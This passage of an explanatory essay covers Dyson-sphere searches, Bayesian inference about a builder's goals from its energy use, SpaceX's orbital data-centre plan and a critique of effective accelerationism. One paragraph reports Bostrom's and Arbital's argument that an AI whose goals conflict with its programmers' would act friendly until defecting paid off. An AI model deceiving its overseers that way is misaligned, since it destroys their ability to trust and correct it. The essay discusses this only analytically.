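*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) contrasts the view that life evolves to use as much energy as its environment offers with the view that it uses only as much as it needs to reach some optimal level. The paper argues that humanity could settle into a sustainable balance well below Type I, even after substantial population growth, and that a Type II civilisation would have to find a use for its energy.

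The clearest test would be a singleton that could enclose its star, knew how to do it safely and chose not to. That would count against a physical law, but not against the selection explanation, which requires rivals, or the instrumental explanation, which allows for bounded goals. An equally useful test would be a civilisation that had faced no competition for a million years and was still capturing more energy each century. The selection explanation could account for that growth only as a habit left over from earlier competition.

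An observer could easily mistake an ambitious civilisation's low power use for restraint. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes civilisations that do most of their computing efficiently at home while using few resources to send probes, archives and "seed systems" to nearby stars. Such a civilisation might occupy a large region on very little power.

### Rich countries that stopped using more

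Nobody has yet observed a singleton, but some rich countries have stopped increasing their energy use without a fuel shortage forcing them to. The United States used about 95 exajoules in 2000 and about the same in 2023, while its economy grew by about 60 per cent after inflation. Because its population also grew, its energy use per person fell by about a sixth. Britain's energy use fell by more than a quarter over the same period, from about 9.6 to 7 exajoules, while its economy grew by about 40 per cent.

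These figures leave out the energy that other countries use to make goods for Americans and Britons. When a steelworks in Wales closes and its customers buy Chinese steel instead, British energy use falls although Britons use as much steel as before. To correct for this, economists calculate an energy footprint:

footprint = energy used at home + energy used abroad to make imports − energy used at home to make exports

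Estimates that count the energy embodied in net imports generally show less levelling-off than the national figures do. For Britain, this correction would cancel the entire fall in energy use since 2000 if the energy embodied in its annual net imports had risen by 2.6 exajoules over the same period.

For the United States, the correction for imports can't explain most of the gap between growth in energy use and growth in output. If American energy use had kept pace with the economy, it would have reached about 150 exajoules in 2023, roughly 55 more than it did. That difference is about a third of all the energy China used that year, and only a small part of China's energy goes into goods for America. But adding a few exajoules for imports would be enough to turn level energy use into a slow rise. So there is strong evidence that output can grow much faster than energy use, but weaker evidence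 that rich people's total energy use has stopped growing.

The levelling-off counts against the view that every society uses as much energy as it can get. It fits the instrumental explanation if people's wants are limited or efficiency has grown faster than their wants, though high prices and climate policy could also have caused it. It doesn't rule out selection, because world energy use kept rising as other countries grew, and the American share fell from about 24 to 16 per cent. The United States lost share without being displaced, much like the 99 states that held their energy use constant while one grew. The rising world total needs no correction for trade, since the world as a whole can't move its factories elsewhere.

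### Searching the sky for waste heat

A civilisation that used its star's light would give off infrared radiation. Suppose it intercepts 15 per cent of the light of a star at 4,000 kelvin and releases the heat at 255 kelvin. The star dims by only 15 per cent in visible light, but by Wright and colleagues' formula it becomes several hundred times brighter at long infrared wavelengths. Astronomers can therefore look for a civilisation's heat even if it doesn't capture most of its star's light.

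The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used this effect to look for civilisations that span whole galaxies, using data from WISE, an infrared space telescope that mapped the entire sky. In the third *Ĝ Infrared Search* paper, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 were bright enough for the figure to exceed 50 per cent, including Arp 220, a galaxy full of dust and young stars.

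Dust is the main difficulty for such searches, because it also absorbs starlight and emits infrared. An ordinary spiral galaxy can look as though a civilisation were using 10 per cent of its light. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that is the light of 10 billion average stars, so the survey could have missed a civilisation with billions of Dyson spheres.

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for individual Dyson spheres among about five million Milky Way stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light-years. WISE had detected about 320,000 of these stars at both infrared wavelengths they needed. They compared each one with 220,745 models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres, and about 11,000 fitted well. A neural network then removed stars in glowing clouds of gas and dust, and further checks removed young stars and poor images, leaving seven candidates.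 All were M dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, and each seemed to give off between 7 and 17 per cent of its energy as infrared.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, examined the stars themselves and found them to be normal M dwarfs, without the signs of youth that would normally go with so much dust. That left the infrared unexplained. But WISE's images are blurred, and at these wavelengths it can't separate a star from a galaxy a few arcseconds away. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, had already found radio sources near three of the seven, and M dwarfs rarely give off detectable radio waves. Later checks have found evidence of a background galaxy behind every one of the seven, though not equally good evidence:

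| Candidate | Evidence that a background galaxy produces the infrared |
|---|---|
| D and E | The James Webb Space Telescope photographed a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio telescopes located the active core of a galaxy about five arcseconds away |
| B and C | The infrared comes from beside the star, where older images show a faint object |
| A | A radio source typical of an active galaxy lies almost exactly behind the star |
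| F | Older data contain only marginal signs |

The Webb images come from a later *Project Hephaistos* paper by Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026). *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) studied candidate G. The other verdicts come from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026), which also examined three weaker candidates that astronomers had added later. It found no obvious contaminant for one of them, candidate I. This is weak evidence for a Dyson sphere, because the paper also found none for candidate D, where Webb later detected a galaxy.

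Project Hephaistos has no strong candidate left, but it searched only for spheres that cover at least a tenth of their star and radiate at 100 to 700 kelvin. An earlier paper from the project found that, in the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 has such a sphere. Even if that limit held throughout the Milky Way, it would allow a million of them.

### Why finding nothing settles so little

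The number of civilisations that a search should find is roughly

N × f × q

where N is the number of long-lived technological civilisations in the region, f is the fraction that capture enough starlight and use it, and q is the chance that the search would recognise one. The three explanations are about f, but a search that finds nothing limits only the product. If a hundred such civilisations lived in the region and each had a 45 per cent chance of showing up, the odds of seeing none would be about 1 in 10²⁶. If nobody lived there, seeing none would be certain whichever explanation was right.

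Gurovich cites an argument that the searches keep failing because they can detect only civilisations that share our "more-is-better" attitude to energy. In the formula, that means a low f. This could be true, but restraint explains the lack of detections only if nearly every civilisation practises it. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a single expanding civilisation would be enough to fill a galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They don't conclude that we are alone, because nobody has searched thoroughly for most of the traces such a civilisation might leave.

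A low q is possible too. A civilisation would escape both surveys if it stored its energy, radiated it below 100 kelvin or, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest, got rid of it as neutrinos. Wright and colleagues doubt that a civilisation could keep storing energy by moving stars and planets around, since it would eventually scatter or heat them. Storing the energy as cold, unburned hydrogen would avoid that problem.

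A confirmed Dyson sphere would show that the forecast had come true at least once, but all three explanations predict one. To tell them apart, astronomers would have to find an old civilisation by other means, such as a radio signal, and then measure its waste heat. If the civilisation had had the technology to enclose its star for the past million years and the star still shone normally, that would be strong evidence against a law of fastest dissipation.

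## What energy capture reveals about an agent's final goal

If astronomers confirmed a Dyson sphere, people would want to know what its builders needed a whole star for. If energy is useful for almost any final goal, observers could learn very little about that from the sphere, but they could still learn a few things.

### A machine of unknown purpose

Arbital's alien machine is a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed in places by cables, that explorers find on a distant planet. The cables are superconductors carrying a high-voltage current. Without knowing what the structure does, the explorers can reason that manufacturing often means moving mined materials from one place to another, that it makes sense to build pipes out of something hard, and that superconducting cables carry energy efficiently because they have no electrical resistance. All of this would be true whether the aliens were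 making cars or computers.

The explorers can therefore be confident that the structure had a builder. Suppose they began by thinking there was one chance in a million that anyone had ever built anything on the planet. Suppose also that one builder in a thousand would leave cables like these, while rocks and weather would produce them on only one planet in 10²⁰. After the discovery, the odds in favour of a builder are

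10⁻⁶ × (10⁻³ / 10⁻²⁰) = 10¹¹ to 1

The same cables don't change the odds that their builder wanted paperclips rather than diamonds, because a builder with either goal would have about the same reason to use them. Arbital points out that the end results have almost nothing in common, since a diamond may contain no iron. The two projects resemble each other in their earlier stages.

The explorers should still be careful about what they mean by a builder. If machines had been copying themselves on the planet for millions of years, natural selection could have shaped the cables without anyone wanting anything, just as it produced the stacks of specialised cells that let an electric eel deliver several hundred volts. The engineering would still be better evidence of somebody with a goal than the amount of power captured. Forests capture sunlight across whole continents, and a distant galaxy's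 infrared glow can be mistaken for a Dyson sphere's.

We might also learn less about builders from very good engineering than from mediocre engineering. Arbital notes that two very strong chess programs are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, which have their own quirks. Similarly, a perfect Dyson sphere might look the same whoever built it, while one that avoided a useful metal for no practical reason might tell us something about its builders' customs.

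### Four possible builders

Bayes's theorem gives the general rule for this kind of inference:

P(goal | capture) = P(capture | goal) × P(goal) / P(capture)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought a goal was before seeing the captured star, and P(capture | goal) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to capture a star's energy. Dividing by P(capture), the overall chance of seeing a captured star, makes the updated probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 100 per cent.

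Suppose an observer knows that an agent was able to enclose its star, and considers four final goals equally likely. Three of these goals would very probably lead the agent to enclose the star.

| Final goal | Before | Chance of enclosing the star | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 25% | 95% | 23.75% | 32.8% |
| Flourishing lives | 25% | 95% | 23.75% | 32.8% |
| Digits of pi | 25% | 95% | 23.75% | 32.8% |
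| Untouched nature | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 1.7% |

The fourth column adds up to 72.5 per cent, which is P(capture). Dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The observer can nearly rule out the agent that loved untouched nature, but has learned nothing about which of the other three it was.

Information theory measures how much uncertainty is left, in bits, as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each goal. Four equally likely goals give 2 bits, the amount that two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle. After the observer sees the enclosed star, 1.68 bits remain. "Nothing" is therefore too strong, but the observer has learned only about a third of a bit.

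An unenclosed star would have been much more informative, because only one of the four goals makes it likely. If the agent could have enclosed its star and didn't, the chance that it wanted untouched nature rises to 86 per cent, and the uncertainty about its goal falls to 0.79 bits.

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. We might know which goal its designers gave it, or which human mind it was copied from and so whose motives it may have inherited. Failing both, we can rely on instrumental reasons that hold for many goals. The third method works without knowledge of the goal because many different goals give an agent reason to do the same things, such as capture energy. Seeing an agent capture energy therefore reveals little about its final goal. An observer would learn more about that goal by finding out who designed the agent.

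The 95 and 5 per cent figures are assumptions, and there may be enough exceptions to convergence to put many real goals nearer to 5. The starting probabilities matter too. Suppose the observer had good reason to be 97 per cent sure that a civilisation wanted to leave nature alone, with 1 per cent for each of the other goals. After seeing the civilisation's star enclosed, the observer should still think it 63 per cent likely that it wanted to leave nature alone, and look for a special reason why it built the sphere.

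### How the energy is spent and what is left alone

To tell the first three builders apart, the observer needs evidence that some of them would be more likely to produce than others. Suppose nearly all the sphere's power runs computers. The pi calculator would very probably use it this way (say 95 per cent), and the agent that wants flourishing lives might, if it simulates them (50 per cent). The paperclip maker probably wouldn't (5 per cent). An agent that loved nature but had enclosed its star anyway is hard to predict, so 25 per cent is a rough guess.

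Next, the observer finds that the builders have kept one planet with life on it lit and cool. A complete sphere would overheat a planet like Earth, so they must have given up some power or gone to the trouble of shielding it. Suppose the chances of this are 1 per cent for paperclips and for pi, 80 per cent for flourishing lives and 90 per cent for untouched nature. If the two findings are independent for any given goal, the observer's beliefs change as follows:

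| What the observer knows | Paperclips | Flourishing lives | Digits of pi | Untouched nature | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent could enclose its star | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 bits |
| It did | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2% | 1.68 bits |
| Nearly all the power runs computers | 3% | 33% | 63% | 1% | 1.17 bits |
| It spared a living planet | 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 3% | 0.35 bits |

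The spared planet reduces the uncertainty about as much as the other two findings together, because the builders gave something up to spare it, and doing so wouldn't help them make paperclips or calculate pi. But this assumes they had no instrumental reason to spare it. A pi calculator might keep the planet to study it, or because it suspected that someone powerful was watching. If the chance that a pi calculator would keep the planet were 10 per cent instead of 1, and the same for a paperclip maker, the probability that the builders' final goal is flourishing lives would be 78 per cent instead of 95.

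In Bostrom's more worrying version of this problem, a machine that wants only decimals of pi might be put in a situation where it gets the most decimals by promoting human welfare. It would then act as if it cared about people until it expected to get more decimals by acting differently. According to Arbital, an advanced AI whose goals conflict with its programmers' would by default try to look friendly. Bostrom adds that an agent might even change its final goals if others could read them and would offer better deals to a more trustworthy partner. So kindness from an agent that still needs something from others is weaker evidence of its final goals than kindness from a singleton that doesn't.

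Civilisations with different goals look most alike while they are still growing. As long as good sites for energy collectors remain, a paperclip maker and a pi calculator both have reason to build more collectors first. The paperclip maker would probably also run a great many computers during this period, to plan its factories. Light from distant galaxies left them long ago, so an observer is more likely to see a civilisation there at this stage.

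### If the explanation is a law, or competition, or a love of energy

The four-builder calculation assumed that agents capture energy because it is useful. If a law of physics made every civilisation enclose its star, all four builders would be certain to do so, and the observer would learn nothing about their goals from seeing a sphere. An observer who initially thought there was an even chance of such a law should, after seeing the sphere, put the probability that the nature lover built it at 15 per cent rather than 1.7 per cent.

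Competition can change the calculation in two ways. First, it may have removed most nature lovers before the observer looks. If they started at 1 per cent and the other three goals at 33 per cent each, seeing an enclosed star would reduce the observer's uncertainty by only about 0.06 bits, because the one goal that the sphere counts against was already unlikely. Second, competition can change what the survivors do. A civilisation that loved nature but had dangerous neighbours might enclose its own star to power the defence of a hundred others. If that raised its chance of building from 5 to 60 per cent, there would still be a 17 per cent chance that the builder loved nature. Whether competition also narrows down the other three goals depends on the dispute between Land and Shulman, which the sphere wouldn't settle.

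Some agent might also want energy for its own sake. If we add it as a fifth possibility, give all five a starting probability of 20 per cent, and assume that it would certainly enclose its star, then seeing the sphere raises its probability to 25.6 per cent, against 24.4 per cent for each of the three agents that want energy as a means. An agent that values energy itself is only slightly more likely to build the sphere than one that wants to make paperclips.

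Agents with different final goals would differ in what they did with surplus energy. A paperclip maker would make paperclips with it, and an agent that valued having energy would keep it. One that valued using energy might burn it for no further purpose.

### SpaceX's million satellites

We can test this on SpaceX's plan for data centres in orbit, because the company has explained its aims. In January 2026 it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to a million satellites, at heights of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. The company called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. SpaceX must have at least one satellite working by November 2033 and finish by November 2040, according to Jaime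 and Bass in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX orbital data centers approved by FCC*.

It would be a very small step. According to *Starmind*, SpaceX's web page for the project, the first design would use an average of 120 kilowatts for computing. A million of them would use 120 gigawatts, about 0.6 per cent of the power humanity uses now, and would raise humanity's rating on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale by about 0.0003. Matching the Sun's output would take roughly three million billion times as many.

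SpaceX and its founder, Elon Musk, have given several reasons for the plan. The sentence about Kardashev II, as quoted by GeekWire, also mentions AI applications for billions of people and a future for humanity on more than one planet. When Musk announced that SpaceX had bought his AI company xAI, he said that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, and that the business would pay for bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars. Universe Today's *Elon Musk Lays Out a New Vision of AI Satellites* reports this and cites Martin Peers, an editor at The Information, who thinks the merger was without question "financially motivated". Musk also spoke of making a "sentient sun" to understand the universe, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Merger With SpaceX Reveals Terrifying Goal of 'Sentient Sun' AI Satellites*.

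In most of these statements, the captured energy is a means. It powers computers, which earn the money to take people to Mars. But Prisco's *Elon Musk’s plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s* (2026) also quotes Musk as saying that "any self-respecting civilization" should reach at least Type II, which sounds more like a standard to meet regardless of how the power is used. The FCC's announcement of the approval went further. According to ABC Color's *EEUU autoriza a SpaceX a lanzar un millón de satélites* (2026), it mentioned the data to be processed for people on Earth, then presented progress towards Kardashev II as the plan's more fundamental promise.

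The satellites themselves can't show which of these aims matters most, because each of them is a reason to launch. Other companies with other owners have similar plans. StartupCafe's *SpaceX primește aprobarea autorităților din SUA* mentions Google's Project Suncatcher, which sent its first chips into orbit in October, and an application by Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, for up to 51,600 satellites. One would learn more from a situation in which the aims called for different decisions:

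| If SpaceX mainly wanted | It would |
|---|---|
| Cheap computing | Stay on the ground if power there became cheaper |
| Profit | Drop the satellites if another business paid better |
| A settlement on Mars | Spend the earnings on Mars even if more satellites would earn more |
| To reach Type II for its own sake | Keep adding collectors after customers had all the computing they wanted |

These goals aren't mutually exclusive, unlike the four builders. Musk could want all of them, his shareholders might mostly want the second, and the US government might want something else. Brendan Carr, who chairs the FCC, spoke of keeping America ahead in superintelligence.

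SpaceX has explained its plans, which is evidence the explorers on Arbital's planet lacked. But a company has reasons to make its plans sound attractive whatever its actual goals are. When Musk made his announcement, SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jim Cashel, who writes about satellite internet, told Universe Today that he assumed the figure of a million was convenient for publicity and the share sale.

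The plan does count against one possible aim, preserving the natural night sky. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse permission, partly because bright satellites would spoil that sky. SpaceX went ahead, so it presumably doesn't value an untouched sky more than whatever it expects to gain. The FCC's approval is weaker evidence of the FCC's own values, because the agency rejected the objections about optical astronomy and the environment as outside its powers.

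### From a tendency to the "will of the universe"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states that one goal of effective accelerationism is to acknowledge the universe's supposed bias towards energy-capturing civilisations and help it along. The physics behind that bias is weak, but even if it were sound, the inference from it to what people should do might still contain three separate mistakes.

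One is to treat a means as an end. Early in the notes, life extracts energy to preserve and copy itself. By the time Jezos discusses the will of the universe, extracting energy on an ever-grander scale has become the goal. A change of wording makes this shift easy to miss. The notes first describe matter turning free energy into entropy, and later describe civilisations turning it into "utility". A burning coal seam produces plenty of entropy, but utility has to be useful for something. Jezos mostly explains it as whatever helps a civilisation maintain itself and grow. If growth means capturing more energy, the explanation is circular. In the collector example, an agent that reinvested for ever would end up with the largest supply of energy and no paperclips.

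The orthogonality thesis allows for agents that want energy for its own sake, and wanting it that way is not in itself a mistake, but it would be for someone who originally wanted energy for what they could do with it and has forgotten that reason.

Another possible mistake is to treat a tendency as a purpose. Bostrom warns against this with the example of someone who says their car didn't want to start. A lump of coal has a tendency to burn, but it doesn't try to get itself lit. Even a process that produces minds with purposes need not have a purpose itself. Natural selection gave people curiosity, but as Arbital points out, it doesn't follow that the true purpose of curiosity is to spread genes. Jezos may mean "will of the universe" only as a figure of speech, since the notes put it in quotation marks and explain it as a thermodynamic bias, but in that case the phrase gives nobody a reason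 to obey.

The last of the three is to treat a fact as a value. Written out, the argument needs a premise that the notes don't defend:

1. The universe favours futures in which civilisations capture more energy.
2. People ought to promote whatever the universe favours.
3. So people ought to help civilisations capture more energy.

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Here only the second premise makes that move, and it is hard to believe. Thermodynamics favours the rusting of steel bridges, but engineers still paint them to prevent it. Anyone who wanted to follow the growth of entropy should prefer black holes to civilisations. Arbital makes a similar point about instrumental convergence, that a strategy can be useful for making both paperclips and diamonds without being good for people.

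It is also odd to urge people to support a law of nature, because if the outcome is certain, it will happen without their help. Jezos could answer that only the direction is certain and that people can affect the speed. That is consistent, but he would still need a reason why sooner is better.

### The best case for e/acc

The strongest version of the position doesn't assume that the universe has a will. The notes call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" and argue that maintaining it will require new sources of energy beyond the solar system, where most free energy lies. If life and intelligence are worth preserving, and both need free energy, then a civilisation has good reason to learn how to reach more of it. This argument avoids all three mistakes because it treats energy as a means, ascribes no purpose to the universe, and states its value judgement openly as a premise.

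A convergent strategy can also happen to be the right thing to do. Arbital, which does not support e/acc, mentions an argument that some people find compelling and that would strengthen e/acc's case. Matter left alone sits unused until its protons decay or the expansion of the universe tears it apart, but if someone turned it into people, they could enjoy themselves.

The notes' case for free markets can also stand on its own. Jezos argues that central planners rely on crude models and incomplete information, so many competing experiments will find uses for a technology that the planners would miss. He supports this with Fisher's theorem in genetics, which relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. This is a reasonable argument about how to discover things, but fitness in the theorem only means success at reproducing, and bacteria in a hospital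 can become fitter in ways that harm patients.

However, once the aim is to preserve life and intelligence, faster energy capture is good only when it serves that aim. If life could otherwise last five billion years, until the Sun begins to swell, waiting a thousand years before expanding would use up one five-millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one in five million. A supporter of e/acc can reply that waiting on a single planet has its own dangers, such as a war or an asteroid. That may be right, but it is an argument about risks, which a thermodynamic bias doesn't help to settle.

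Jezos also has to assume that competition will favour the things worth preserving. He sees no need to worry about "zombies", highly intelligent systems without consciousness, because he thinks they would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. The notes give no evidence for this. If consciousness used resources without helping systems compete, competition would tend to remove it, and the universe could fill with civilisations that captured a great deal of energy but had no conscious experience.

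### What a true law would leave open

Suppose the law proposed in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* were true, and every civilisation able to enclose its star did so and used the power as fast as it could. One might calculate digits of pi, another simulate happy lives and a third make paperclips. If each radiated the Sun's output at 300 kelvin, each would produce about 1.3 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy every second, so all three would satisfy the law equally well. Similarly, in the silver experiments, the total heat came close to the maximum whichever of the two samples formed the chain.

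A law like this would defeat some goals, such as keeping every star untouched. But limiting what agents could achieve need not change what they wanted. Gravity stops people from flying by flapping their arms, yet some still wish they could. Even if the law somehow prevented agents with such goals from existing, many other goals could remain possible. If an observer considered a million goals equally likely, ruling out 90 per cent of them would reduce the observer's uncertainty only from 19.9 bits to 16.6.

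A law about how much energy civilisations use wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis either. To do that, it would have to connect intelligence with final goals, for example by making it impossible for a very intelligent mind to have the final goal of calculating decimals of pi. If the law ruled out certain goals for clever and stupid agents alike, the range of possible goals would be smaller, but we still couldn't infer from an agent's intelligence where in that range its goal lay.

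Bostrom's argument implies that the thesis could hold even if e/acc were right that everyone ought to want growth in energy capture. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, he argues, an agent could be extremely skilled at planning and prediction while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future experiences except those that will happen on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to calculate pi could understand the case for e/acc perfectly well and go on calculating pi.

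Instrumental convergence makes the thesis more important in practice. According to Arbital, the list of convergent strategies contains nearly everything an agent needs to survive and grow, so agents with quite different final goals can do both. An agent therefore doesn't have to value survival and growth for their own sake to last long enough to become powerful. A civilisation that has lasted a billion years and holds a thousand stars may value survival and stars only as a means to something else.

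An agent that wanted as many happy lives as possible would have as much reason to enclose its star as one that wanted paperclips, so an enclosed star would not be evidence that its builders were greedy. Bostrom also cautions against assuming that a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as renouncing material acquisitiveness, and an agent that left its star alone might simply have wanted something very small.
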